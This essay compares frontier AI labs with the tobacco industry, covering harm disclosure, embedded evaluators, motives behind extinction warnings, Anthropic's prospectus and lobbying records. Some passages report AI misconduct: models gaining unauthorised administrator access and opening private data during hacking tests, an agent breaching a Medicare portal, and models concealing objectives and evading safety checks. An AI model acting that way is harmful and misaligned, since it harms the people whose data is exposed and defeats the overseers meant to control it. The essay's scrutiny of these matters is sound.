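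Among the newer labs, OpenAI has faced a similar complaint. In December 2025 *Wired* reported that the company had become reluctant to publish research on how AI might damage the economy, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues that the team was under pressure to act as the company's advocate. This fits the tobacco playbook better than anything in OpenAI's safety research does, but *Wired* described reluctance to publish forecasts and analysis, not concealment of a known harm.

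Delays in disclosing harm also matter. According to *Information Age*, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the government did not learn of it until September. The delay shows poor monitoring if OpenAI discovered the breach only in September. If it knew in June, it did not tell the people affected for three months.

A company can also make leaks less likely. In May 2024 *Vox* revealed that departing OpenAI employees would lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former staff from the promise. While the agreements were in force, former employees' silence was poor evidence that they had nothing to report.

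The absence of damning documents from AI labs is also weak evidence that none exist. If a lab had a memorandum like Teague's today, the public would probably not have seen it yet. The first research on the tobacco industry's papers came 41 years after the Frank Statement, and Anthropic is five years old.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators working inside a lab might find such a memorandum without a lawsuit. Whether the public heard about it would depend on who is allowed to publish, redact or delay the evaluators' reports.

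*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and that Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic then gave nearly that much access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published that October, Anthropic said it cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

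OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Each organisation works within a scope agreed in advance. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, under the terms in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Delaying publication can be legitimate. Security researchers usually give a company time to repair a flaw before they announce it, because criminals could otherwise exploit it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked for time to fix findings before publication in the principles it published in September. A delay makes sense for a hole in its computer systems, but it makes less sense for a finding that its monitoring works worse than it has claimed, because only OpenAI could benefit from that delay.

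Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This right is valuable because, if OpenAI kept something from the evaluators, they could at least warn readers that they had not seen everything. Transluce has only six weeks to check how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

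These short projects fall well below the standard in GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, co-written by Stephen Casper, which recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way to escalate serious concerns. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge, though he praises the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily.

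Both companies' terms are still much better than the tobacco committee's. Lawyers and publicists supervised that committee, and its grants steered scientists away from studying the tobacco companies' products. METR and Apollo have investigated the AI labs' products and published unflattering findings. Neither set of agreements binds Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

The evaluators' independence could weaken in other ways. Apollo sells software for monitoring AI agents, and Goodfire's investors include Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. More importantly, the labs choose their evaluators and decide whether to invite them back. Suppose OpenAI renewed its agreements with the two organisations that found the fewest problems and dropped the other two. Even if all four had reported honestly and OpenAI had redacted nothing, the next round of reports would probably be more favourable. This is another case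 of industrial selection, which a redaction rule can't prevent. It would help if a regulator or another independent body chose the evaluators.

The tobacco documents also give a reason to be wary of voluntary agreements. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document, written for a large British cigarette company, showing that the industry knew its voluntary agreements with governments didn't work. Companies promoted them anyway, to prevent binding rules and to improve their standing with officials. This history is a reason to judge OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements by the reports that come out of them, though it isn't evidence of what either company intends.

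Even a frank report may change little. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. METR could publish a full report concluding that a new Claude model was dangerous, and Anthropic could still release the model.

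## Why tobacco firms denied harm and AI companies announce it

Cigarette companies denied for decades that their product killed people. As late as 1994, the heads of seven American tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. By contrast, in May 2023 three heads of AI companies, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

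Amodei drew this contrast himself on CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025. He said that cigarette and opioid companies "knew there were dangers, and they didn't talk about them", and certainly didn't prevent them. He said AI companies could end up in the same position. By his standard, a company has to act on a danger as well as announce it.

Many people doubt that the announcements are sincere. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, some in Silicon Valley think Amodei exaggerates the risks to help Anthropic's reputation and business. He answered that people can already check some of his claims, and that the rest depend on what happens in the future.

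### What a company could gain from warnings

The simplest explanation is that a warning advertises the product, since a model capable of threatening humanity must also be capable of business tasks such as accounting. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided its peers around the world agreed. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) pointed out that the company had filed confidentially to sell shares only days earlier. Critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing".

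Some warnings about AI make much better advertisements than others. Amodei has said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years, a saving many employers would pay for. But a warning that a model may hide its objectives from its developers describes a defect in the product. And if warnings of doom reliably helped sales, Meta would probably use them too, since it knows more about advertising than any other lab. Yet Mark Zuckerberg did not sign the 2023 statement, and in 2017 he called talk of AI doomsday "pretty irresponsible".

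Another explanation is that warnings about the future distract people from the harm AI does now. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making. He argues that tobacco companies asked for more evidence of present harm, while AI companies change the subject to possible catastrophes. Even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of disaster.

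Kayser-Bril's main example is an open letter of March 2023, in which Elon Musk and other executives asked for a pause in training new language models, though none of them paused. At the time, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and worrying about discrimination and deepfakes. Government papers from 2016 and 2021 had not listed the collapse of society among AI's risks, but by September 2023 the president of the European Commission was repeating the industry's warning and praising its voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned this together and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked.

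The letter is good evidence against Musk, who signed it the same month he was setting up xAI. It isn't evidence of the same contradiction in Altman, Amodei or Hassabis, because they didn't sign it. The timing also has a more ordinary explanation, since ChatGPT had come out four months earlier and made people think harder about AI.

In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. They studied more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The warnings might still crowd out other subjects in parliaments, which can debate only so many bills in a year.

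The third explanation is that the companies want protection from competition. Cory Doctorow, who described how platforms decay once their users can't leave, thinks AI companies have the reverse problem because their customers can leave easily. In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (2026), he recalls asking makers of AI gadgets at a trade show what they would do if their chatbot supplier raised its prices. All of them said they could switch with a click. Each lab therefore has to start on a better model as soon as a rival releases one, and never gets to enjoy the profits from its previous one.

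The labs could escape by agreeing to stop competing, but antitrust law forbids that, and Chinese developers would carry on without them. Doctorow suspects that fear of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could persuade a government to permit such an agreement. In his account, the large firms want relief from competing with one another, whereas in the usual story of regulatory capture they want rules that small firms can't afford to follow.

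This would explain why the labs ask for a slowdown that covers everybody. But someone who sincerely feared an arms race would ask for the same thing, so the request doesn't help distinguish the two motives. Doctorow's point about switching doesn't depend on his other claim, that the companies lose money on every new customer. That claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's accounts, since its sales grew enormously in 2026 while its operating loss stayed small.

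The explanations also differ in how much governments would have to do. Warnings meant to distract from present harms work best if politicians then do little, while warnings meant to limit competition require them to do a great deal. A lab might want light rules on present harms and strict rules on who can build advanced models, but critics who believe this have to show it from the lab's lobbying.

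### Newport's dilemma

Cal Newport, who coined the term "doom trolling", thinks the companies are in the wrong whatever their motive. If they believe their products might wreck the economy or destroy humanity, he says, they should stop immediately and put all their resources into stopping everyone else. If they don't believe it, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" for the benefit of a few shareholders. He wants them to behave like ordinary consumer companies, which explain what their products are good for and affirm that they don't intend to cause a catastrophe.

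Few people would defend a company that frightened the public with a danger it didn't believe in. The other half of the dilemma is weaker. One of Newport's readers commented that it leaves out money, and wrote that oil companies in the 1970s knew their business posed grave risks and went to great lengths to hide them. A company can evidently believe its business is dangerous and continue anyway, so the fact that Anthropic continues doesn't prove it is lying.

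A worried AI company that followed Newport's advice on publicity but kept developing AI would talk about the benefits, say nothing of its fears and reassure the public, much as the cigarette companies did. Newport would presumably reply that the company should have stopped, but that reply depends on whether stopping would help.

### Whether others would build it anyway

The usual answer to Newport is that other companies would build the same technology with less care. A sincere person could believe this. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is r₀ if a careful lab stops. If it continues, there is a probability q that it will stay in the lead and build the most important systems itself, which lowers the risk to r₁. Otherwise it has only made its rivals hurry, and the risk rises to r₂. Continuing is safer than stopping only if:

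q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₂ < r₀

In an example with invented figures, the risk is 20% if the lab stops (r₀), 12% if it continues and leads (r₁), and 25% if it continues and doesn't lead (r₂). The lab should then continue if its chance of leading is above about 38%. Continuing lowers the overall risk to 18.5% if that chance is 50%, and raises it to 21.1% if the chance is 30%.

So the dilemma has a way out, but it depends on numbers that nobody can measure, and the people who estimate them also own shares. A founder who becomes a little more optimistic about staying ahead, and raises q from 30% to 50%, now has a reason to continue instead of stopping, and continuing can make them very rich.

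Cigarette makers could have made the same argument, since if one of them had closed, its customers would have bought another brand. They also sold filtered and "light" cigarettes as the safer choice, and a court later found that they knew these were no safer. The argument depends on Anthropic's models actually being safer than the ones that would replace them. Outsiders can partly test this by comparing how different companies' models behave.

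History gives some reason to worry about r₂, the risk when a careful lab joins the race and loses. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders wanted an alternative to OpenAI. One commenter on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, a forum thread from soon after ChatGPT appeared, observed that the leaders in the race people feared all presented themselves as safety companies. ChatGPT had also drawn billions of dollars from people who would otherwise have ignored AI. But Google had already built its own chatbot, and somebody would probably have released one soon. Labs founded out of fear of AI seem to have brought the race forward more than they caused it.

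Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, proposes a different test. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says he isn't sure what is right for someone who can't stop the race but might run it more safely. But he is sure that anyone who takes on such a task must do everything possible to change the situation that made it necessary. By this test, a sincere lab would work very hard to end the race and would speak plainly about why.

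Soares thinks Anthropic fails. When Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September 2026 whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei talked about something else. According to Soares, the closest he came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei has elsewhere put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. He may consider that low, but someone who saw only the interview would not guess that his estimate was that high.

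### Scott Alexander's reply to the critics

Alexander (2026) rejects all of the critics' explanations in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, has argued for years that advanced AI is dangerous. He says that experts outside the companies worry just as much, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

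To support his claim about outside experts, he cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics who did not work for a company. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. He adds that two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now spend their time warning about AI. The third, Yann LeCun, is not worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

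Alexander overstates some of this. He says that Hinton had no affiliation with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023 and quit to speak out. The survey may have attracted people who already worried about AI, and Alexander gives no comparable figure for company employees. Big tech also funds many academics, so they aren't fully separate from the industry, but it would be odd if that money had made them more afraid.

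The survey is strong evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear, but they could still be profiting from it. Companies that sell burglar alarms, for example, have a reason to talk about burglary more than most people do.

Alexander's best evidence comes from Amodei's past. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology, Amodei took part in a discussion about the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about it. The record is 62 pages long. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglect safety and hoped to get them to cooperate. His safety team at the time was just him and Paul Christiano.

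Other founders also voiced these fears before there was a chatbot to promote, so none of them could have made the fears up for that purpose. Musk was calling AI an existential threat in 2014, and Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI began, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Amodei also wanted rival labs to cooperate nine years before Doctorow attributed that wish to their need to escape competition.

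Money can make a belief prominent even when the people who hold it are sincere. Investors choose which founders to fund, and a founder who sincerely expects AI to transform the world makes a more persuasive pitch than one who expects a useful office tool. The market could therefore fill the top jobs with sincere believers. Founders who start out sincere may also decide differently later, when they have shareholders, salaries and computing bills to consider.

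A *New Yorker* account that Alexander quotes at length supports both sides. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley gave the executives a presentation on how to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps through a coalition of labs that would work with an international body resembling NATO. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, did not see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking how they could raise more money and win.

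Alexander reads the story as proof that Amodei meant what he said, since there was nothing to sell at the time. But OpenAI was a small nonprofit without shareholders, and the plan for cooperation still failed because people there wanted to win. If rivalry was that strong in 2017, it is unlikely to be weaker at companies that have promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing. Amodei himself stayed three more years. The account is Hedley's recollection of an argument Hedley lost, so Brockman might describe it differently.

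That leaves the claim that the plots would be foolish. Warnings can backfire. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, and gave as a reason that the people building the technology admit it could threaten humanity. A company that raised the alarm to win friendly rules would not have wanted that. But companies often do foolish things, and Kayser-Bril's explanation needs no plot, because executives can repeat whatever brings them attention and investment. The warnings clearly didn't scare investors away. *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d'Ancona, 2026) reports that Anthropic was valued at more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading.

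### Resignations and other costs

Sincere and cynical companies can easily make the same statements, so actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of sincerity. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years helping to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon expected people to suspect that such fears were a "marketing stunt", and he denied that they were.

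In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) explains that the researcher thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. In his account, researchers could see the hazards but continued because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

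The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend), wrote that Coxon was right. Hubinger said that he and his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". It is difficult to see this as a sales pitch. Hubinger was telling the public that Anthropic didn't know how to control what it was trying to build, while the company was preparing to list its shares.

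Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. Coxon left ten weeks before the listing, which made the average Anthropic employee worth $59 million on paper, by d'Ancona's figures. How much he gave up is uncertain, because people who leave technology companies usually keep the shares they have already earned. The amount was clearer for Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024 and stood to lose about $2 million in shares because he refused to promise never to criticise the company.

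These resignations are strong evidence against the idea that people at the labs talk about extinction to raise the share price. They are weaker evidence about the executives who stayed. They also support the critics on a different point, because Coxon left over his belief that competition, not concern for safety, decided what his employers did. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts that Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic and resigned in February 2026, wrote of how hard it was to let values govern actions there. Each such resignation makes the warnings easier to believe but also removes someone who could object from inside the company.

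A company can also end up benefiting from a sacrifice. Anthropic risked a great deal by refusing the Pentagon's terms. D'Ancona, who is scathing about the company, writes that the row greatly improved its image. Claude rose to first place in the app rankings as annoyed users cancelled ChatGPT. Anthropic couldn't have counted on that, so the refusal is still evidence of sincerity. The next refusal will be weaker evidence, because Anthropic now knows that customers may reward it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also credits the company with doing things he appreciates "at substantial cost", though he finds other things it has done deeply disappointing.

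The founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares is harder to weigh. At the first trading price, each founder's stake was worth an average of $26.7 billion. Someone who keeps a fifth of that still has more than $5 billion, and is unlikely to make different decisions about AI to have $6 billion. But the size of the donations also depends on the share price. By d'Ancona's count, pledges from founders and staff and the company's own contributions came to $390 billion. A founder who wants to cure diseases with that money has an unselfish reason to want Anthropic to grow.

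### What Anthropic tells investors

If Anthropic used its warnings mainly to impress investors, they should be loudest in the prospectus it wrote to sell them shares. The prospectus has a long risk section, but length alone means little, because companies list every danger they can think of so that shareholders can't sue them for leaving one out. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports 69,800 words on risks, against 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) puts the section at 93 pages, against 38 for SpaceX's. But the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words without warning of a threat to anyone's survival.

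The wording is more informative than the length.

| Subject | What Anthropic or its staff told the public | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Amodei has put the chance at 10% to 25% | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Keeping control | Hubinger said there was no plan yet for superintelligence | Models may advance faster than the company's safety measures |
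| AI acting alone | Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet | Autonomous systems could cause harm "at scale without human intervention" |
| Slowing down | Anthropic suggested in June that the world might benefit, if other developers agreed | Its success depends largely on having the best models |

The passages quoted by Nolan, Mills and Ortutay describe the same dangers but leave out the earlier odds and dates. Mowshowitz read the prospectus closely and found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones. He thinks Anthropic wants credit for a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

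He is right about extinction. The sentence on existential risk concerns advanced AI in general, and Anthropic begins another warning "Even if our own models do not cause such harm". Anthropic is much more direct about smaller failures. It discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of their hacking skills. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and opened a person's private information. Anthropic said it found no sign that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

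Anthropic also makes admissions of a kind that no cigarette company made to its shareholders in the 1950s. It says its models now do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. It says models have become better at evading safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

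The parts of the offering that Anthropic designed to attract buyers have a different tone. Its investor website features a passage from the founders' letter about faster science, economic growth and cures for major diseases, though the letter adds that anything so powerful "can be used for ill as well as good". Anthropic evidently expected to sell more shares by promising cures than by warning of extinction. That is fairly strong evidence against the theory that AI companies warn of doom as a form of marketing, at least to investors, although these investors had all heard the warnings by then.

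Anthropic tells journalists that it believes there is a serious chance of extinction, but it has softened the point for investors. Commercial pressure seems to be making the company quieter about danger, which is the opposite of what Newport and Doctorow suspect and closer to what happened in the tobacco industry. The source of that pressure was already clear in the draft prospectus, where Anthropic conceded that the returns on its safety spending were unclear and stressed that it had to keep releasing models to stay competitive, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

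Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that Anthropic describes harms to the world only as possible costs to itself. This is partly because a prospectus is legally meant to tell buyers how they might lose money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, proposes that the company publish a second document on the risks to everyone else, which would suit a public benefit corporation. This is close to his own work, since he maintains a register of 103 such risks with the charity Oxfam. But he did find a real gap. The prospectus mentions extinction and, once, people's overreliance on AI, but it never mentions workers losing their skills, a less dramatic harm that researchers have already observed among doctors. Kayser-Bril could fairly cite this omission as an example of his argument.

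Chakravorti also noticed that Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation". Its lawyers therefore have a reason to want fewer such statements, and the company now has public shareholders who may agree with them. Tobacco companies also worried that their statements would be used against them in court, so they admitted as little as they could.

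## Whether AI companies lobby as big tech and tobacco did

A company that warns the public about AI may still fight regulation in private, so its lobbying is a useful check on its public statements. Critics accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, but they use the phrase for two opposite complaints. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. On that view, a large company may want strict rules because they keep smaller competitors out. By contrast, the 17 AI policy specialists interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) worried mainly that the industry's influence would leave rules weak, missing or aimed at the wrong goals.

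### The study of "Big AI"

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 tactics that companies and friendly officials can use to bend regulation, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They based the list partly on earlier research into the tobacco, oil and drug industries.

| Category | Tactics | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political donations |
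| Conflicts of interest | 3 | Officials who take industry jobs, or the reverse |
| Influence through the market | 4 | Setting technical standards, recruiting small firms to oppose a rule |
| Evading the law | 6 | Ignoring laws, misinterpreting them, punishing whistleblowers |
| Influence on knowledge and debate | 10 | Funding research, hype, playing down harm |

Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum. The other 75 came from Reuters and covered three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Two members of the team labelled each article separately, then settled their differences. They counted 249 instances and found at least one tactic in 89 of the 100 articles. The most frequent tactics, apart from attempts to shape public debate, were ignoring existing laws (17%,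 apparently of all the articles) and misinterpreting them (14%). The most common excuse was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15).

Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum's articles but only 3% of those from Reuters. The researchers had collected the forum's articles because they concerned capture, so the 40% is a poor measure of how common lobbying is. The Reuters figure may be too low, since lobbying often goes unreported. The labels also depended a good deal on who was reading. Before they discussed an article, the two readers had chosen exactly the same tactics in 21 cases and had none in common in 35.

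The likeness to tobacco is partly a result of the method, since researchers who search with a list drawn from tobacco's tactics will tend to find them. The list is also broad enough to count exaggerating what AI can do and playing down its harms as separate tactics. Birhane and colleagues don't claim to measure whether any of these tactics changed a law.

The study also does not separate the newer labs from the older firms. Its "Big AI" includes OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese lab DeepSeek alongside Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, and it gives no counts for each company. The researchers kept only Reuters articles whose titles contained one of 17 terms. The terms included OpenAI, Musk, Google and Meta but not Anthropic, so an article about Anthropic was included only if its title contained another term. The laws at issue covered antitrust, privacy, copyright and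 labour. Google and Meta have long records on the first two, while the complaints about copyright apply at least as well to the newer labs. The study is reasonable evidence that the industry uses these tactics, but judging whether Anthropic or OpenAI behaves like Meta requires looking at each company's record.

### Positions on state and federal laws

The US Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so the main fights have been over state laws and whether a federal law should override, or pre-empt, them. Cigarette companies relied heavily on pre-emption. When American cities began to restrict smoking in the 1980s, the companies lobbied state legislatures for weak laws that cancelled the cities' stronger ones. Victor Crawford, a former tobacco lobbyist, later explained that the industry could not win city by city.

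California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state sue if a model caused a disaster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Federal law overriding state laws |
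|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Did not endorse it; asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU rules instead | In favour |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed | Against, unless the federal law is at least as strict |
| Google | Opposed | Did not endorse it | In favour |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step after Newsom signed it | In favour |
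| xAI | Elon Musk supported it | No clear position | No clear position |

In August 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen accused the AI industry of hypocrisy for warning of cyberattacks after blocking regulation, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026). On this record the charge fits OpenAI, Google and Meta much better than it fits Anthropic. xAI is harder to place because Musk backed SB 1047, but in December 2025 his company sued to overturn another California law that requires developers to describe their training data.

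The labs disagree less about laws that mostly require disclosure. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticised an early version of New York's RAISE Act because smaller companies might have faced heavy fines for technical violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version closer to California's law in December 2025, and both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have disagreed over laws that would let outsiders test their models. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill that required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue companies that didn't comply. Weeks later OpenAI endorsed a version without those parts, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026)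 explains that the state's Senate passed a testing requirement in July in an economic development bill, but the House version has nothing on AI. If the two chambers don't agree by 5 January 2027, the bill fails. Illinois already has a law that goes part of the way, requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

The clearest test of attitudes to pre-emption came in 2025, when Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years without setting federal rules to replace the state ones. Amodei publicly opposed the freeze, arguing that ten years was far too long for such a fast-moving technology and might leave nobody overseeing it, and he asked for a national transparency standard, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The Senate removed the freeze after the Republican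 senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew her support, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration's Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*.

OpenAI published a plan for a federal AI law in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the plan gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on the tests, the danger thresholds or the assessing bodies. If Congress passed such a law, the companies could escape state rules at once, while the public might wait years for a working system of tests. Of everything in OpenAI's record, this plan is closest to what the cigarette companies did in state capitals, although unlike OpenAI, those companies did not offer to let a government agency test their products.

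Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation safety. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic wanted state laws to stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its proposal. It also suggested fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue and rising with each repeat violation, so that a very large company could not treat them as a small running cost.

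### Lobbying budgets and political committees

Meta spent about $26 million lobbying the federal government in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each, which for Anthropic was roughly four times as much as the year before. Both labs are much smaller than Meta, and OpenAI spent a larger share of its revenue on lobbying (about 0.02%) than Meta did (about 0.01%).

These totals miss a good deal of influence, because a chief executive who can call the president doesn't need a large lobbying department. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported one successful appeal to the president in May.

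Donations are another route to influence. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, Amazon, Google and Meta each gave $1 million to his inauguration fund, as did Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. Birhane and colleagues mistakenly describe these as donations by the four companies to his campaign. Altman also gave $1 million personally. Musk gave far more, putting $250 million into groups that supported Trump before the election.

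Since 2025, AI money has also gone into super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, chiefly from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. It supports candidates who want light, nationally uniform AI rules. Meta set up its own committees, which have concentrated on state elections, although Birhane and colleagues describe a single super PAC formed by Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and Zuckerberg.

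Anthropic has funded the opposing side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That gift was more than six times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in all of 2025. In a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future campaigned against Alex Bores, the state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, while a committee linked to Public First Action supported him.

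Brockman donated as a private citizen, and OpenAI had welcomed the act that Bores sponsored. Still, a legislator considering a similar act will probably pay more attention to the money than to OpenAI's statement. It would be unfair to attribute Brockman's donations to everyone at OpenAI, but he helps run the company, so his donations are better evidence of what its leaders want than any investor's politics are.

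### Labs with the same investors on opposite sides

AI labs do not always adopt the politics of their investors. In June 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon and Google, already Anthropic's biggest corporate backers, were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year freeze, as were lobbyists for Microsoft and Meta. Amodei argued against it in the *New York Times* that same month.

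OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed different versions of the Massachusetts bills, although Amazon, Microsoft and the venture firm Sequoia had all invested in both labs by 2026. Shared founders do not predict positions on legislation any better than shared investors do. Musk co-founded OpenAI but supported SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed, and Anthropic's founders had all worked at OpenAI before taking the opposite side from it on pre-emption.

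This counts heavily against the simple claim that a lab inherits its political conduct from its founders or investors, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's positions are unselfish. Anthropic already published a safety framework when it endorsed SB 53, so the law would require little change from it and would oblige its competitors to do the same. Many of its customers are businesses, which may prefer a supplier with a reputation for caution. Google and Meta run consumer services that states might regulate in dozens of ways, so a general freeze on state regulation would have helped them more. A company's products and existing voluntary practices seem to predict its lobbying better than its ownership does.

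### When a company asks for rules

Supporting regulation is still weak evidence of good intentions, because companies with poor reputations have done it too. In March 2019 Zuckerberg wrote in the *Washington Post* that the internet needed new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. American law generally protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post, and in 2021 he told Congress that large platforms should keep this protection only if they had adequate systems for finding and removing illegal material. Facebook had already spent billions more than its smaller competitors on such systems. He suggested easier terms for those competitors, but a growing rival would eventually have had to pay for systems like Facebook's.

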